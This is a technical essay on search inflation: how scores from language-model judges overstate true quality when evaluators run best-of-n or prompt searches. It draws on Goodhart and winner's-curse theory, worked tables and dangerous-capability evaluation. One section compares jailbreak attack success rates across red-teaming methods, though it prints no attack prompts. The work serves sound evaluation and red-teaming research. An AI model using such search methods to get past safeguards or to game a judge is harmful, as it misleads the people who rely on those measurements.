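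Theory gives some reason to expect the parabola for small amounts of optimization. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) prove that when items are gradually reweighted toward high proxy scores, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately A√KL + B·KL. With A = α and B = −β, this is Gao's best-of-n formula. It comes from a series expansion that holds for almost any proxy, so the same form may well describe a language-model judge, with different coefficients.

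### What the view predicts

If the evaluator's gold score follows d(α − βd), where d = √KL and β is positive, the true quality of her selected result declines beyond a certain search budget. She can't detect this decline from the judge's score, because its average never falls as the budget grows.

The gap between the judge's score and the gold score should also widen with the budget, and the formula suggests how fast. If the judge's average score rises roughly in proportion to d, with slope a, then

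search inflation ≈ (a − α)d + βd²

Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 raises d from 1.18 to 2.43, which roughly doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The straight line only approximates the judge's score, but the evaluator doesn't have to predict that score because she can see it.

A better judge should move the peak later, because β fell steadily as reward models got larger. But the judge has to be better at ranking attempts at the same task. In Landesberg's data, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from GPT-5 recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help it choose between answers to one prompt.

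A stronger target model should not by itself widen the gap. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap for both of their policy sizes, and got similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. An evaluator who tests a new model with last year's judge should therefore see higher gold scores but about the same inflation. This prediction looks the weakest, because the accuracy of Fiedler's judges depended so much on whose answers they were grading.

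Finally, if one evaluator reaches an average judge score of 8 by sampling and another reaches it by rewriting prompts, their gold scores should be similar, even if their KL divergences are not. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. He reports no sampling run with the same pass rate, so the case doesn't refute the prediction, but it suggests the prediction may fail for methods that adapt to the judge.

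### Fitting the curve to hand-checked results

Dividing the best-of-n formula by d turns it into a straight line:

R/d = α − βd

Two budgets are enough to draw the line, and a third gives some idea of whether the points fall on a line. Suppose the evaluator keeps the judge's top transcript for each of a set of similar tasks at each budget, and experts score those transcripts from 0 to 10 on the judge's rubric. All the scores here are invented.

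| Budget n | d | Judge's average | Experts' average | Gain R | R/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.66 | 4.60 | 2.97 | 0.97 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 5.80 | 3.43 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| 30 | 1.56 | 6.70 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 1.03 |

A least-squares line through the last column gives α = 1.80 and β = 0.50. The curve then peaks at d = 1.80, or about 70 attempts, where the experts' average should be 3.62, so she would stop near there.

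Suppose she had run 300 attempts per task and the judge's average was 8.20. The fitted curve puts the experts' average at 3.55, a gap of 4.65 points. A single attempt already had a gap of 1.00, so the search inflation is 3.65 points. Going from 70 attempts to 300 would have lowered real quality very little, but it would have made her reported score much more misleading.

Her fit is more useful for correcting a score than for choosing a budget, because locating the peak requires precise averages. If the experts' average at 30 attempts were 3.70 instead of 3.60, the predicted peak would move to about 160 attempts, and if it were 3.50, to about 40. When individual expert scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, she needs 400 independently checked winners at one budget to reduce the standard error to 0.1. The estimate for 300 attempts varies much less, from about 3.4 to 3.8 across the same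 three averages, far below the judge's 8.20.

Best-of-n depends only on the judge's ranking, so, as Gui and colleagues note, one labeled pool of attempts gives the gold score at every budget up to the size of the pool. The evaluator can also concentrate her labels on the attempts the judge ranks highest. If she draws 30 attempts at random from a pool of 300, the one the judge prefers will be among the pool's top 30 about 96% of the time.

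With a real judge, the line may not slope down. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), language-model judges picked the best of N responses, and a larger language model graded the picks. The average gain over a single response was 7.8 points at N = 4 and 17.2 points at N = 40. Dividing by d gives 9.8 and 10.4, so the line through the two points slopes slightly upward, which implies a gain curve with no peak. The judges may have been good enough for the peak to lie far beyond 40 samples, or there may be no peak. The grader came from the same family as one of the judges, so it could have shared some of that judge's mistakes.

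### The need for gold labels

The main difficulty for this view is that the formula describes the gold score, but the evaluator sees only the judge's score. She cannot estimate α or β from judge scores alone, however many attempts she makes, so she always needs some human labels.

Defenders of the view can reply that labels at a few small budgets may be enough, because Gao's formula extrapolated well. An evaluator could label the winners at 3, 10 and 30 attempts, then use the formula to calculate the rest of the curve.

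Gui and colleagues advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the labeled pool, because a fault near the very top of the ranking has almost no effect on small searches. Suppose the judge gives its top 0.1% of scores to worthless transcripts. The winner of 30 attempts falls in that region only 3% of the time, so the experts could hardly tell this judge from one without the fault. The chance rises to 26% with 300 attempts and 63% with 1,000.

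Choi and colleagues tested their own formula by estimating A and B on 30% of a set of human-rated items and predicting the gain on the other 70%. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone, both with human raters as the proxy and with GPT-4o as a judge. But they checked the predictions only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 and make no forecast beyond it. Even keeping the better of two answers exceeds that limit, with a KL divergence of 0.19.

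The successful extrapolation to 60,000 samples is evidence, but it concerns reward models trained on labels from the gold model itself. Nobody trained the evaluator's judge on her experts' labels, so she has less reason to expect its errors to grow smoothly toward the top of the ranking. It is safer to label the top of the pool she has actually searched and use the curve to smooth the results in between, though the more labels she places at the top, the less she needs the curve. Gui and colleagues offer a stopping rule that doesn't require a parabola. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, she can stop at the first budget where one more attempt no longer raises the estimated gold score.

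The evaluator also can't take coefficients from her judge's training. In Aouad and colleagues' proposed law, the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A prompted judge has no obvious counterpart to M. Its developer trained it for general use on a vast mixture of text and feedback, and the evaluator added a rubric, whose length doesn't correspond to any term in the formula.

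She can measure how well the judge ranks unselected attempts. In the formula by Choi and colleagues, the initial slope A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human scores, times the standard deviation of the human scores. As a rough guide, Landesberg's correlation of 0.27 among answers to the same prompt would give a slope of 0.38 standard deviations. The overall correlation of 0.47 would give 0.66, which overstates the early gain by about three-quarters.

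## The view that inflation is selection on noise

On a second interpretation, the judge's score is the gold score plus an error unrelated to quality. Search inflation is then the winner's curse, and the gold score need not fall, so the evaluator can do without β, the coefficient that makes Gao's curve hard to fit.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked this out for organizations that choose between projects by estimated value. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect a value 0.85 below the estimate. In the terms used here, a single unselected estimate has no gap on average, and the whole 0.85 is search inflation.

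The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than the paper first reported. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler explain that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. With true values one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. An evaluator who compares thirty slight variations on one prompt is therefore more exposed to this effect than one whose configurations differ greatly in quality.

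### How much of the winner's score is real

Let X be an answer's gold score and Z the judge's error, both normal with mean zero and independent of each other. The judge's score is Y = X + Z. Split the gold score into a multiple of the judge's score and a remainder:

X = kY + remainder, with k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This value of k makes the remainder uncorrelated with Y. For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so picking an answer for its high Y leaves the remainder's average at zero. The winner's expected gold score is therefore k times its expected judge score, however many answers the evaluator tried. Gao and colleagues prove this identity in an appendix. They also show that it holds approximately for any error distribution confined to a narrow range, as long as the gold scores are normal.

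If both variances are 1, k is one half. The judge's scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the winner's average score is √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| Answers tried (n) | d = √KL | Winner's judge score | Winner's gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

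The gap between the two scores equals the gold score in every row, so it grows as more answers are searched, but the answer selected from 10,000 is still better than the one selected from 100. With a less accurate judge, the selected answer has a higher judge score but is worse. If the error variance were 3 instead of 1, the answer selected from 1,000 would have a judge score of 6.48 and a gold score of 1.62.

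Both columns are almost linear in d. From 10 answers to 10,000, the judge's score stays between 1.84 and 1.90 times d, and the gold score is half that. So the noise view amounts to Gao's best-of-n formula with β = 0, which has no peak. The difference between the two slopes corresponds to the shortfall in α that Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to regressional Goodhart.

However, their data rule out the noise view as a full account of reward models. They point out that under this model the gold score must always rise with the proxy score, but in their data it eventually fell. Either the errors had a different distribution or something besides noise contributed. A correlation between the judge's errors and quality would not be enough to produce that shape. If X and Z are jointly normal but correlated, the winner's gold score is still a fixed multiple of its judge score. If the multiple is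 negative, the search does harm from the start, but no fixed multiple can make the gold score rise and then fall.

A defender of the noise view has to claim that evaluators' judges differ from small reward models, or that evaluators stop searching before β matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* gives this some support because it shows a nearly constant gain per unit of d, but only up to 40 samples.

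### A bound for any way of choosing

The derivation above assumes normal scores and a simple rule, which is to take the highest. Evaluators often choose less tidily. They may drop configurations that look broken, prefer a readable transcript among the top few, or switch rubrics halfway. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound that covers all of this. Suppose there are n candidates, each with a measured score and a true mean, where the mean is the average score over independent repetitions of the measurement. Then, whatever rule picks the winner,

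|average of (winner's measured score − winner's true mean)| ≤ σ√(2I)

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the measured scores. It is zero if the choice is independent of the scores, and it is at most log n because a choice among n candidates conveys at most log n nats. The inflation is therefore at most σ√(2 log n).

The main condition is that each score's deviation from its mean is "σ-sub-Gaussian", which roughly means that large errors are no more common than for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any score with a fixed range qualifies. For a judge that grades from 0 to 10, σ is at most 5, or at most 0.5 if each candidate's score is an average over 100 independent tasks. The candidates' errors may depend on each other in any way.

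The proof bounds inflation by the information it requires. If candidate i's score averages Δ above its true mean in the repetitions where i wins, the distribution of its score has shifted in those repetitions, and a shift of Δ requires at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. Averaged over the possible winners, this requirement cannot exceed I, so the average Δ is at most σ√(2I). The argument uses only the fact that a choice occurred, so it applies to any selection rule, whether or not the rule can be written down.

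The same term produced the √K limit in Aouad and colleagues' law, which connects this bound to KL divergence. The connection is exact when an evaluator keeps the highest-scoring of n equally good answers whose scores have independent, identically distributed errors. The term in the middle of the proof then equals log n − (n − 1)/n, the KL divergence of best-of-n, so the inflation is at most √2·σd. For 1,000 answers, this bound is 3.44σ, and the simpler bound from log n is 3.72σ. The actual inflation with normal errors is 3.24σ.

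In other cases the two can differ greatly, because mutual information measures only how much the choice depended on noise. In the example with equal variances, the inflation at 1,000 answers is only 2.29σ, because real differences in quality partly determine the choice. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, one of which was truly better, and the bias shrank as that candidate's advantage grew.

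The count n must include every result the evaluator could have reported, even those she never looked at. In an example from the paper, an analyst correlates 2,000 genes with weight change over one of three periods. Because he chooses the period after looking at the data, he has 6,000 candidates, although he calculates far fewer correlations. An evaluator with 300 answers who might have used any of three rubrics has 900 candidates, which raises the bound from 3.4σ to 3.7σ.

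A search that writes its own prompts chooses from a much longer list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows so many 100-token prompts that the bound from log n is about 47σ, which is still true but useless on a scale from 0 to 10. A tighter bound would require knowing how much information the search gained from the judge's scores.

### Scoring the winner again

If the inflation comes from random error, the evaluator can remove it by discarding the winning score and grading the winner again. The new error played no part in the choice, so the mutual information between them is zero, and so is the bias. One new score is still noisy, but averaging ten with independent errors cuts the noise by a factor of about three, and ten more gradings add little work after a search of 300.

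The evaluator first has to decide what to repeat. If she claims that the model once produced a workable plan, she should have the judge grade the same plan again. If she claims that a configuration reliably produces good plans, she needs new answers from it, because the first ones may have been lucky even if the judge graded them perfectly.

Rescoring on new tasks shows how large this luck can be. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) split the tasks of each of 14 language-model leaderboards in half 200 times. Each time, they picked the leader on one half and rescored it on the other. The leader's first score differed from its second by an average of 2.38 percentage points. They then estimated the inflation from the first half alone, by drawing small random subsets of its tasks and measuring how far the score of each subset's leader fell on the full half. Subtracting this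 estimate reduced the error to 0.73 points.

The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. On the full leaderboards, the largest estimated correction was 3.86 points, for a test with only 50 tasks. The correction was 0.54 points for AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 tasks, and 0.09 points for WildBench, which has 988. Both grade open-ended answers. An evaluator who reports one answer to one question can't reduce the inflation by averaging over tasks. Xu and colleagues kept the released answers and judge scores fixed, so their figures cover luck in the choice of tasks but exclude any variation from running the judge again.

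For searches over prompts and programs, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing a shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly splitting a separate set of tasks into one part for choosing and another for scoring. Averaging over many splits keeps one lucky split from determining the result. The method reports a weighted average of the shortlist rather than the top candidate's score. The weights increase with each candidate's score, but at the setting used in the main experiments, no candidate can get more than 2.7 times the weight of another. The result is therefore closer to the shortlist's average than to the winner's performance, which makes it the wrong measure for an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do.

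The rescoring also has to come after the search. If the evaluator dislikes the new score, returns to the search and checks the next winner on the same tasks, those tasks have become part of the search. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews how this kind of reuse increases error. The error grows as √(log k / N) when an analyst fixes k questions in advance and answers them from the same N data points, but it can grow as √(k/N) when each question can depend on earlier answers.

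Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian shrinkage, which requires no new measurements. It pulls each estimate toward a prior expectation according to how noisy the estimate is. In the example with equal variances, halving the judge's score gives the correct gold score on average. But shrinkage requires knowing k. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which measured this bias in systems that repeatedly revise themselves, found that shrinkage removed most of the average bias but left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings when the loops made their selections using 16 test items. Rescoring is safer when feasible because it doesn't depend on a guess about the noise.

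### Mistakes that the judge repeats

Russo and Zou define a candidate's true mean as its average over repeated measurements. For an evaluator who regrades a fixed answer, that is the judge's long-run average score for the answer, which may differ from the gold score. Her total error therefore has two parts:

judge score − gold score = (judge score − judge's long-run average) + (judge's long-run average − gold score)

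The bound applies to the first bracket, and regrading removes only that one. If the judge always overrates confident answers, it will overrate a confident winner again, so the second bracket will not change however many times she regrades. Splitting the tasks doesn't help either, because the judge applies the same wrong standard to both halves.

The equal-variance example shows how much this matters. The error variance stays at 1, the evaluator searches 1,000 answers, and the only thing that changes is the share of the variance that repeats when the judge regrades the same answer.

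| Share of error variance that repeats | Winning judge score | Average score on regrading | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Half | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| All | 4.58 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The search results look identical in all three cases. The drop in the winning score on regrading measures how much of it was random, but a score that does not drop could mean either that the answer is good or that the judge is consistently wrong about it.

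The contrast is sharper for a judge that only passes or fails answers. In the earlier case of an impossible task, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of answers has a 95% chance of passing at least one of 300 attempts. If the evaluator requires each passing answer to pass a second time, the chance of a false success falls to about 3% when the judge's errors are random, but stays at 95% when they repeat on the same answers.

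A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so all of its error repeats. The "noise" in Gao's identity is scatter from one answer to the next, and scoring the winner again with the same reward model would remove none of it. Rescoring also wouldn't remove the effect of the label noise that Coste and colleagues added, because training turned the randomly flipped labels into fixed errors in the proxy. The noise view's claim that the gold score keeps rising therefore depends on how errors are distributed across answers, while its separate claim that rescoring removes the inflation depends on whether the errors change between gradings.

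A prompted judge has some random error, though much of it may come from the sampling temperature, which the evaluator controls. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compared repeated gradings by 11 judges at a temperature of 0.7 and at zero, where a model nearly always picks its likeliest next word. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation. The judges' severity, or average harshness, moved by at most 9 points in 1,000. The audit concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Severity alone adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out of search inflation, but repeatable errors that favor some answers over others remain. Correcting for severity did not fully close the judges' accuracy gap in the audit.

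High agreement between repeated gradings doesn't show that a judge is good, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) demonstrates. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest score of the judges in that study, 0.992, but was also among those most influenced by the order of the two answers being compared. An evaluator can expose this error by swapping the answers, but not by repeating the comparison in the same order. She can catch other repeatable errors in the same way, by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's length or formatting, and checking whether the score changes.

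This only works for errors the evaluator thinks to test, so a person also has to read the winning answer carefully. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models given only the surface form of paired answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. People who vote quickly may reward the same features as the judge. To find out whether her top-scoring plan would work, the evaluator needs an expert to check its steps.

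## The view that evaluator search is a different problem

The case against using reward-model curves for evaluators starts from the idea that, for a dangerous ability, whether any attempt worked may matter more than how good the selected answer is. If a model writes one workable plan in a thousand tries, a patient user could obtain it, and the other 999 answers hardly matter. Developers already measure success this way when they report pass@5 results.

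### Whether any attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a task is a real success with probability p and a false positive with probability f, and the judge passes every real success. A single attempt then passes with probability p + f. If the attempts are independent, the judge reports at least one success in n attempts with probability

reported rate = 1 − (1 − p − f)ⁿ

The probability that at least one attempt really succeeds is

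true rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.001 and f = 0.009, the judge passes one attempt in a hundred, and one in ten of those passes is real.

| Attempts (n) | Reported rate | True rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 53.9 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 69.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 63.2% | 36.8 |
| 3,000 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 |

The gap between the reported and true rates peaks at about 70 points near 255 attempts. It then closes, because the reported rate cannot go above 100% and the true rate keeps climbing. In the reward-model experiments, by contrast, the gap kept widening as the proxy score rose and the gold score fell.

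If the model can't do the task, p is zero and the gap grows to 100 points. A longer search therefore doesn't reliably fix the estimate. The judge reports a success in almost every search of 3,000 attempts, whether the model succeeds occasionally or never.

When p and f are both small but not zero, the largest gap depends only on the judge's precision, π = p/(p + f):

largest gap ≈ (1 − π) · π^(π/(1 − π))

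The gap can reach 70 points at a precision of 10%, 25 points at 50%, and about 4 points at 90%. The evaluator can estimate π by having experts check a random sample of the judge's passes, and this estimate gives her a worst-case gap for any search budget.

She might try to raise the precision by asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that voting lowers precision whenever it multiplies false passes by a larger factor than real ones. With language-model judges, this happened on MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) but not on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of eight judges, so using different judges would often repeat the mistake.

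### Which pass is real

An evaluator who stops at the first pass has a real success with probability p/(p + f), or 10% in this example, whether she was prepared to make ten attempts or ten thousand. Iyengar gives a formula for the probability that a search of up to n attempts ends with a real success in hand. In the notation used here it is

[p/(p + f)] · [1 − (1 − p − f)ⁿ]

The result is the same if she makes all n attempts and picks one of the passes at random. Her chance of picking a real success is 6.3% at 100 attempts and levels off at 10%. After 1,000 attempts, her results have a 63% chance of including a real success, but the chance that she picked one is only 10%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) draws a similar distinction for systems that choose answers by majority vote. Coverage, the chance that the samples include a correct answer, depends only on what the model could produce,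 while the accuracy of the selected answer has a lower ceiling.

The closing gap in the table therefore describes the model and is not evidence that any particular transcript is a real success. But 1,000 attempts produce only about ten passes, and an expert who reads all ten will find any real success among them.

The 10% figure also assumes that p and f are the same for every task. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write code until it passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked the passing code with more extensive tests. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts allowed. Code for easy tasks passed within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where a pass was more likely to be false.

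Suppose half of an evaluator's tasks are easy for the model, with p = 0.2, and the other half are impossible, with p = 0. For both halves, f = 0.009. With one attempt per task, 92% of the passes are real. If she allows up to 1,000 attempts per task and stops at the first pass, nearly every task passes, but only 48% of the passes are real.

Stroebl and colleagues say their setting differs from Gao's because their ceiling comes directly from false positives rather than from a misaligned reward. The two causes are less distinct than this suggests, since a false positive is also an error in a proxy. The more important difference is that their tests accept or reject each program separately, while a reward model ranks the candidates against each other.

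### Rates that measure different things

Evaluators often use any-success rates to compare models or search methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when comparisons of attack success rates are meaningful. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a method gets a model to comply. The paper requires that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which it calls conceptual coherence, and that each rate validly measure its quantity.

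One of their examples is a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods on the same model. The method with the higher rate drew 392 responses to each request and, in effect, succeeded if any of them passed the judge. The other method revised each prompt over 500 steps but drew only one response at the end. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses, so the two rates are weak evidence of which method is better.

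Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each, with no special method. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses passed the judge. An earlier comparison of 17 methods reported 88% for the best method on the same model and requests, though with a different judge.

This part of their argument assumes a perfect judge. The rise in the true rate from 9.5% at 100 attempts to 63% at 1,000 is also not an error, because the two figures measure different things. To isolate search inflation, an evaluator has to compare the judge's rate with the gold rate at the same number of attempts.

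Even the average success rate of a single attempt can't predict the any-success rate on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one model's single-attempt rate stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, but its any-success rate over 49 attempts varied much more, because the settings changed how success was spread across requests. If two requests each have a 10% chance of success per attempt, their average any-success rate over 49 attempts is 99%. If one has a 20% chance and the other has none, the single-attempt average is still 10%, but the average any-success rate is 50%.

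Search also magnifies differences in the judge's error rates between models. Suppose two models can never do a task, and a judge wrongly passes 0.1% of one model's attempts and 1% of the other's. With one attempt, their reported success rates differ by less than one percentage point. With 100 attempts, one model appears to succeed 9.5% of the time and the other 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example, a report that two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, each search method.

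Some searches don't need to measure a rate, though. They exempt testing that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples rather than measure how common they are. If an expert confirms that one plan would work, the evaluator has shown that the model can write such a plan, no matter how she found it.

### A distance with no starting point

The other argument against transfer is that prompts and scaffolds have no starting distribution comparable to the model before optimization, from which Gao measured KL divergence.

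The evaluator can create a reference distribution by choosing at random among her thirty configurations, but the KL divergence from it then depends on which configurations she listed. Suppose she settles on one configuration and no two configurations ever produce the same output. The divergence is log 30, or 3.4 nats. It would be 5.7 nats if she had listed 300 configurations and zero if she had listed only the winner, even though the winning configuration and its gold score are the same in all three cases. If she wrote the winning prompt after seeing early results, it had zero probability under the original distribution, and the divergence is infinite.

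She could instead use a language model to assign a probability to every prompt. If a 100-token prompt had an average log-probability of −3 per token, settling on it would put her 300 nats from the start. With another language model, the average might be −4 and the distance 400 nats, and the choice between the two is arbitrary. Either distance would be far outside the data of Gao and colleagues, who ran best-of-n only to about 10 nats.

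A possible counterexample is that Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling law for best-of-n and exponential tilting, which is evidence that a KL-based law can cover more than one method. But both methods reweighted answers sampled from a single model, which gave them a well-defined starting point that an evaluator's search lacks.

KL divergence is also the wrong measure for an any-success question. It describes how far the selected answer's distribution has moved, but whether any attempt succeeded depends on the whole pool of attempts. When a pass/fail judge passes 1% of attempts, the divergence has practically reached its limit of 4.6 nats after 1,000 attempts. The true rate in the worked example still rises from 63% to 95% between 1,000 and 3,000 attempts, and no function of KL divergence can describe that rise.

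Many searches also learn from the judge. The any-success formulas don't cover these searches because they assume that every attempt has the same p and f. With a precision of 10%, a search that builds on the first attempt that the judge passes will be building on a false positive nine times out of ten. Its later attempts may then resemble that false positive, which would make f rise faster than p. Measuring the size of this effect would require experiments on adaptive search.

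### Where the two problems meet

Someone who thinks the curves do transfer can reply that treating attempts as independent is an idealization for any-success rates too. In data that Iyengar analyzed, Llama 3 8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The solve rates measured for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

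False positives can cluster in the same way. Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate of 0.9% because it passes every attempt on 0.9% of tasks and gives no false positives on the rest. The share of tasks with a false positive then stays at 0.9% however many attempts the evaluator makes, whereas the formula with f = 0.009 and p = 0 predicts 93% at 300 attempts. To predict the result of a search across tasks, the evaluator needs to know how both p and f vary between tasks, just as someone using Gao's formula needs to know α and β.

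Much of the best-of-n mathematics also still applies even if the KL argument is correct. As long as the attempts are independent draws from a fixed procedure, n is well defined, and the formula by Gui and colleagues gives the gold score for each n without using KL divergence. The evaluator can no longer use the parabola in d or any coefficients measured on other systems.

The two problems are even more alike when the judge gives graded scores and the evaluator counts any score above a threshold as a success. At least one attempt passes exactly when the highest-scoring attempt passes, so the reported any-success rate is also the rate at which the best-of-n winner passes. The gold score depends on which passing answer the evaluator selects.

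Suppose 1% of attempts are real successes, and the judge always gives them a 9. It gives a 10 to another 0.1% of attempts, all of them worthless. Every other attempt scores below 9, which is the threshold.

| Attempts (n) | At least one real success | Randomly chosen pass is real | Top-scoring answer is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 60.8% | 57.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 87.6% | 70.4% |
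| 1,000 | 100.0% | 90.9% | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | 100.0% | 90.9% | 5.0% |

All three columns come from the same attempts and scores. The chance that the search contains a real success keeps rising, and the chance that a randomly chosen pass is real levels off at the judge's precision. But if the evaluator keeps the top-scoring answer, the chance that it is real rises and then falls, much like the gold score in Gao's experiments.

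*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out when this reversal happens. The top-scoring answer is correct only if the best correct answer outscores the best incorrect one. With normally distributed scores, more sampling helps at first if correct answers have the higher average, but it eventually hurts if the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out. A long search finds the extremes of both groups, and the top score then comes from the group with the wider spread.

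Yano and colleagues predict the turning point without labels by fitting two normal distributions to the scores and treating the one with the higher average as the correct answers. This is risky for rare abilities. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a search of 300 attempts contains 0.3 real successes on average, so a high-scoring group would probably consist of false positives.

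A judge that scores from 0 to 10 also has a maximum score, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit. Iyengar proves that, when ties are broken at random, the chance that the winner is real approaches the fraction of top-scoring answers that are real. The evaluator can estimate that fraction by having experts check a sample of the answers that scored 10, without choosing a starting distribution or fitting a curve.

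## Does the true score fall, or only lag behind?

Both the same-curve view and the noise view imply that an answer that wins a long search with a judge's score of 9 is probably worse than a 9. They differ on whether the gold score only lags behind the judge's score or eventually falls. If it falls, the evaluator should have stopped searching sooner.

Whether the true score falls or only lags behind depends on where the judge makes its largest errors. Scoring a bad answer 3 instead of 1 has no effect, because an answer with a 3 never wins. The true score falls only if the judge overrates bad answers so much that they reach the very top of its ranking, because long searches pick their winners from there.

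### Light and heavy tails

Normally distributed errors that are unrelated to quality never make the true score fall, because very large errors are so rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. All other distributions, including the normal, are light-tailed.

Suppose gold scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a judge with no maximum score gives an answer a 20. The answer could be average (gold score 0, error 20) or very good (gold score 2, error 18). If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 18 is more than 10¹⁶ times as likely as one above 20, so the score is strong evidence of quality. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, an error above 18 is only 1.4 times as likely as one above 20, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

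Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They take all outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and ask what happens to their average gold score as the threshold rises. It returns to the average for unselected outputs if three conditions hold:

- the error is independent of the gold score;
- the error is "subexponential", a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed;
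- the gold score has a finite mean, and its tail is thinner than the error's by a factor that grows faster than the threshold.

If a short search improved the gold score, a long enough one must therefore undo the improvement. By contrast, the average gold score provably grows without limit if the error is still independent but has a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential, and gold scores have no upper limit.

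A judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't have heavy-tailed errors in this sense, because no error can exceed 10 points. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But it doesn't prevent every fall in the true score, because a judge's errors may depend on how good the answer is.

### Errors that depend on quality

A footnote by Kwa and colleagues has an example with only light tails. Gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores answers exactly if their gold scores are below −1 or above 1. On the middling answers in between, it makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. These errors average zero at every level of quality. Among answers that the judge scores above 1, the average gold score is 0.74. Among those it scores above 3, about 5% of all answers, the average is 0.34, because most are middling answers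 with large positive errors. The footnote gives zero as the limit of this average as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because the search still favors the best of the middling answers. With independent errors, the average would grow without limit.

Gui and colleagues work out the limits for several kinds of error when gold scores have a fixed range.

| Judge's error | Gold score of the winner as the budget grows |
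|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all answers | Rises to the best possible score |
| Laplace, with exponential tails | Rises to a plateau |
| Student's t, with heavy tails | Returns to the average of a single attempt |
| Normal, with the widest spread for poor answers | Can end below a single attempt |

In the last case, a very long search picks its winner from whichever level of quality has the widest errors. A judge of dangerous plans could plausibly score sound plans consistently but give technical-sounding nonsense anything from 1 to 10, depending on whether it detects the nonsense. In simulations with the widest errors on poor answers, the gold score fell by as much as 1.9 standard deviations. In one of the failing simulations, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

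Heavy tails may also have no visible effect at realistic budgets. The tails of Student's t distribution get thinner as its degrees of freedom increase. In the simulations, the gold score had fallen after 512 attempts whenever there were 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30, it was still rising at that point, although in theory it must eventually fall.

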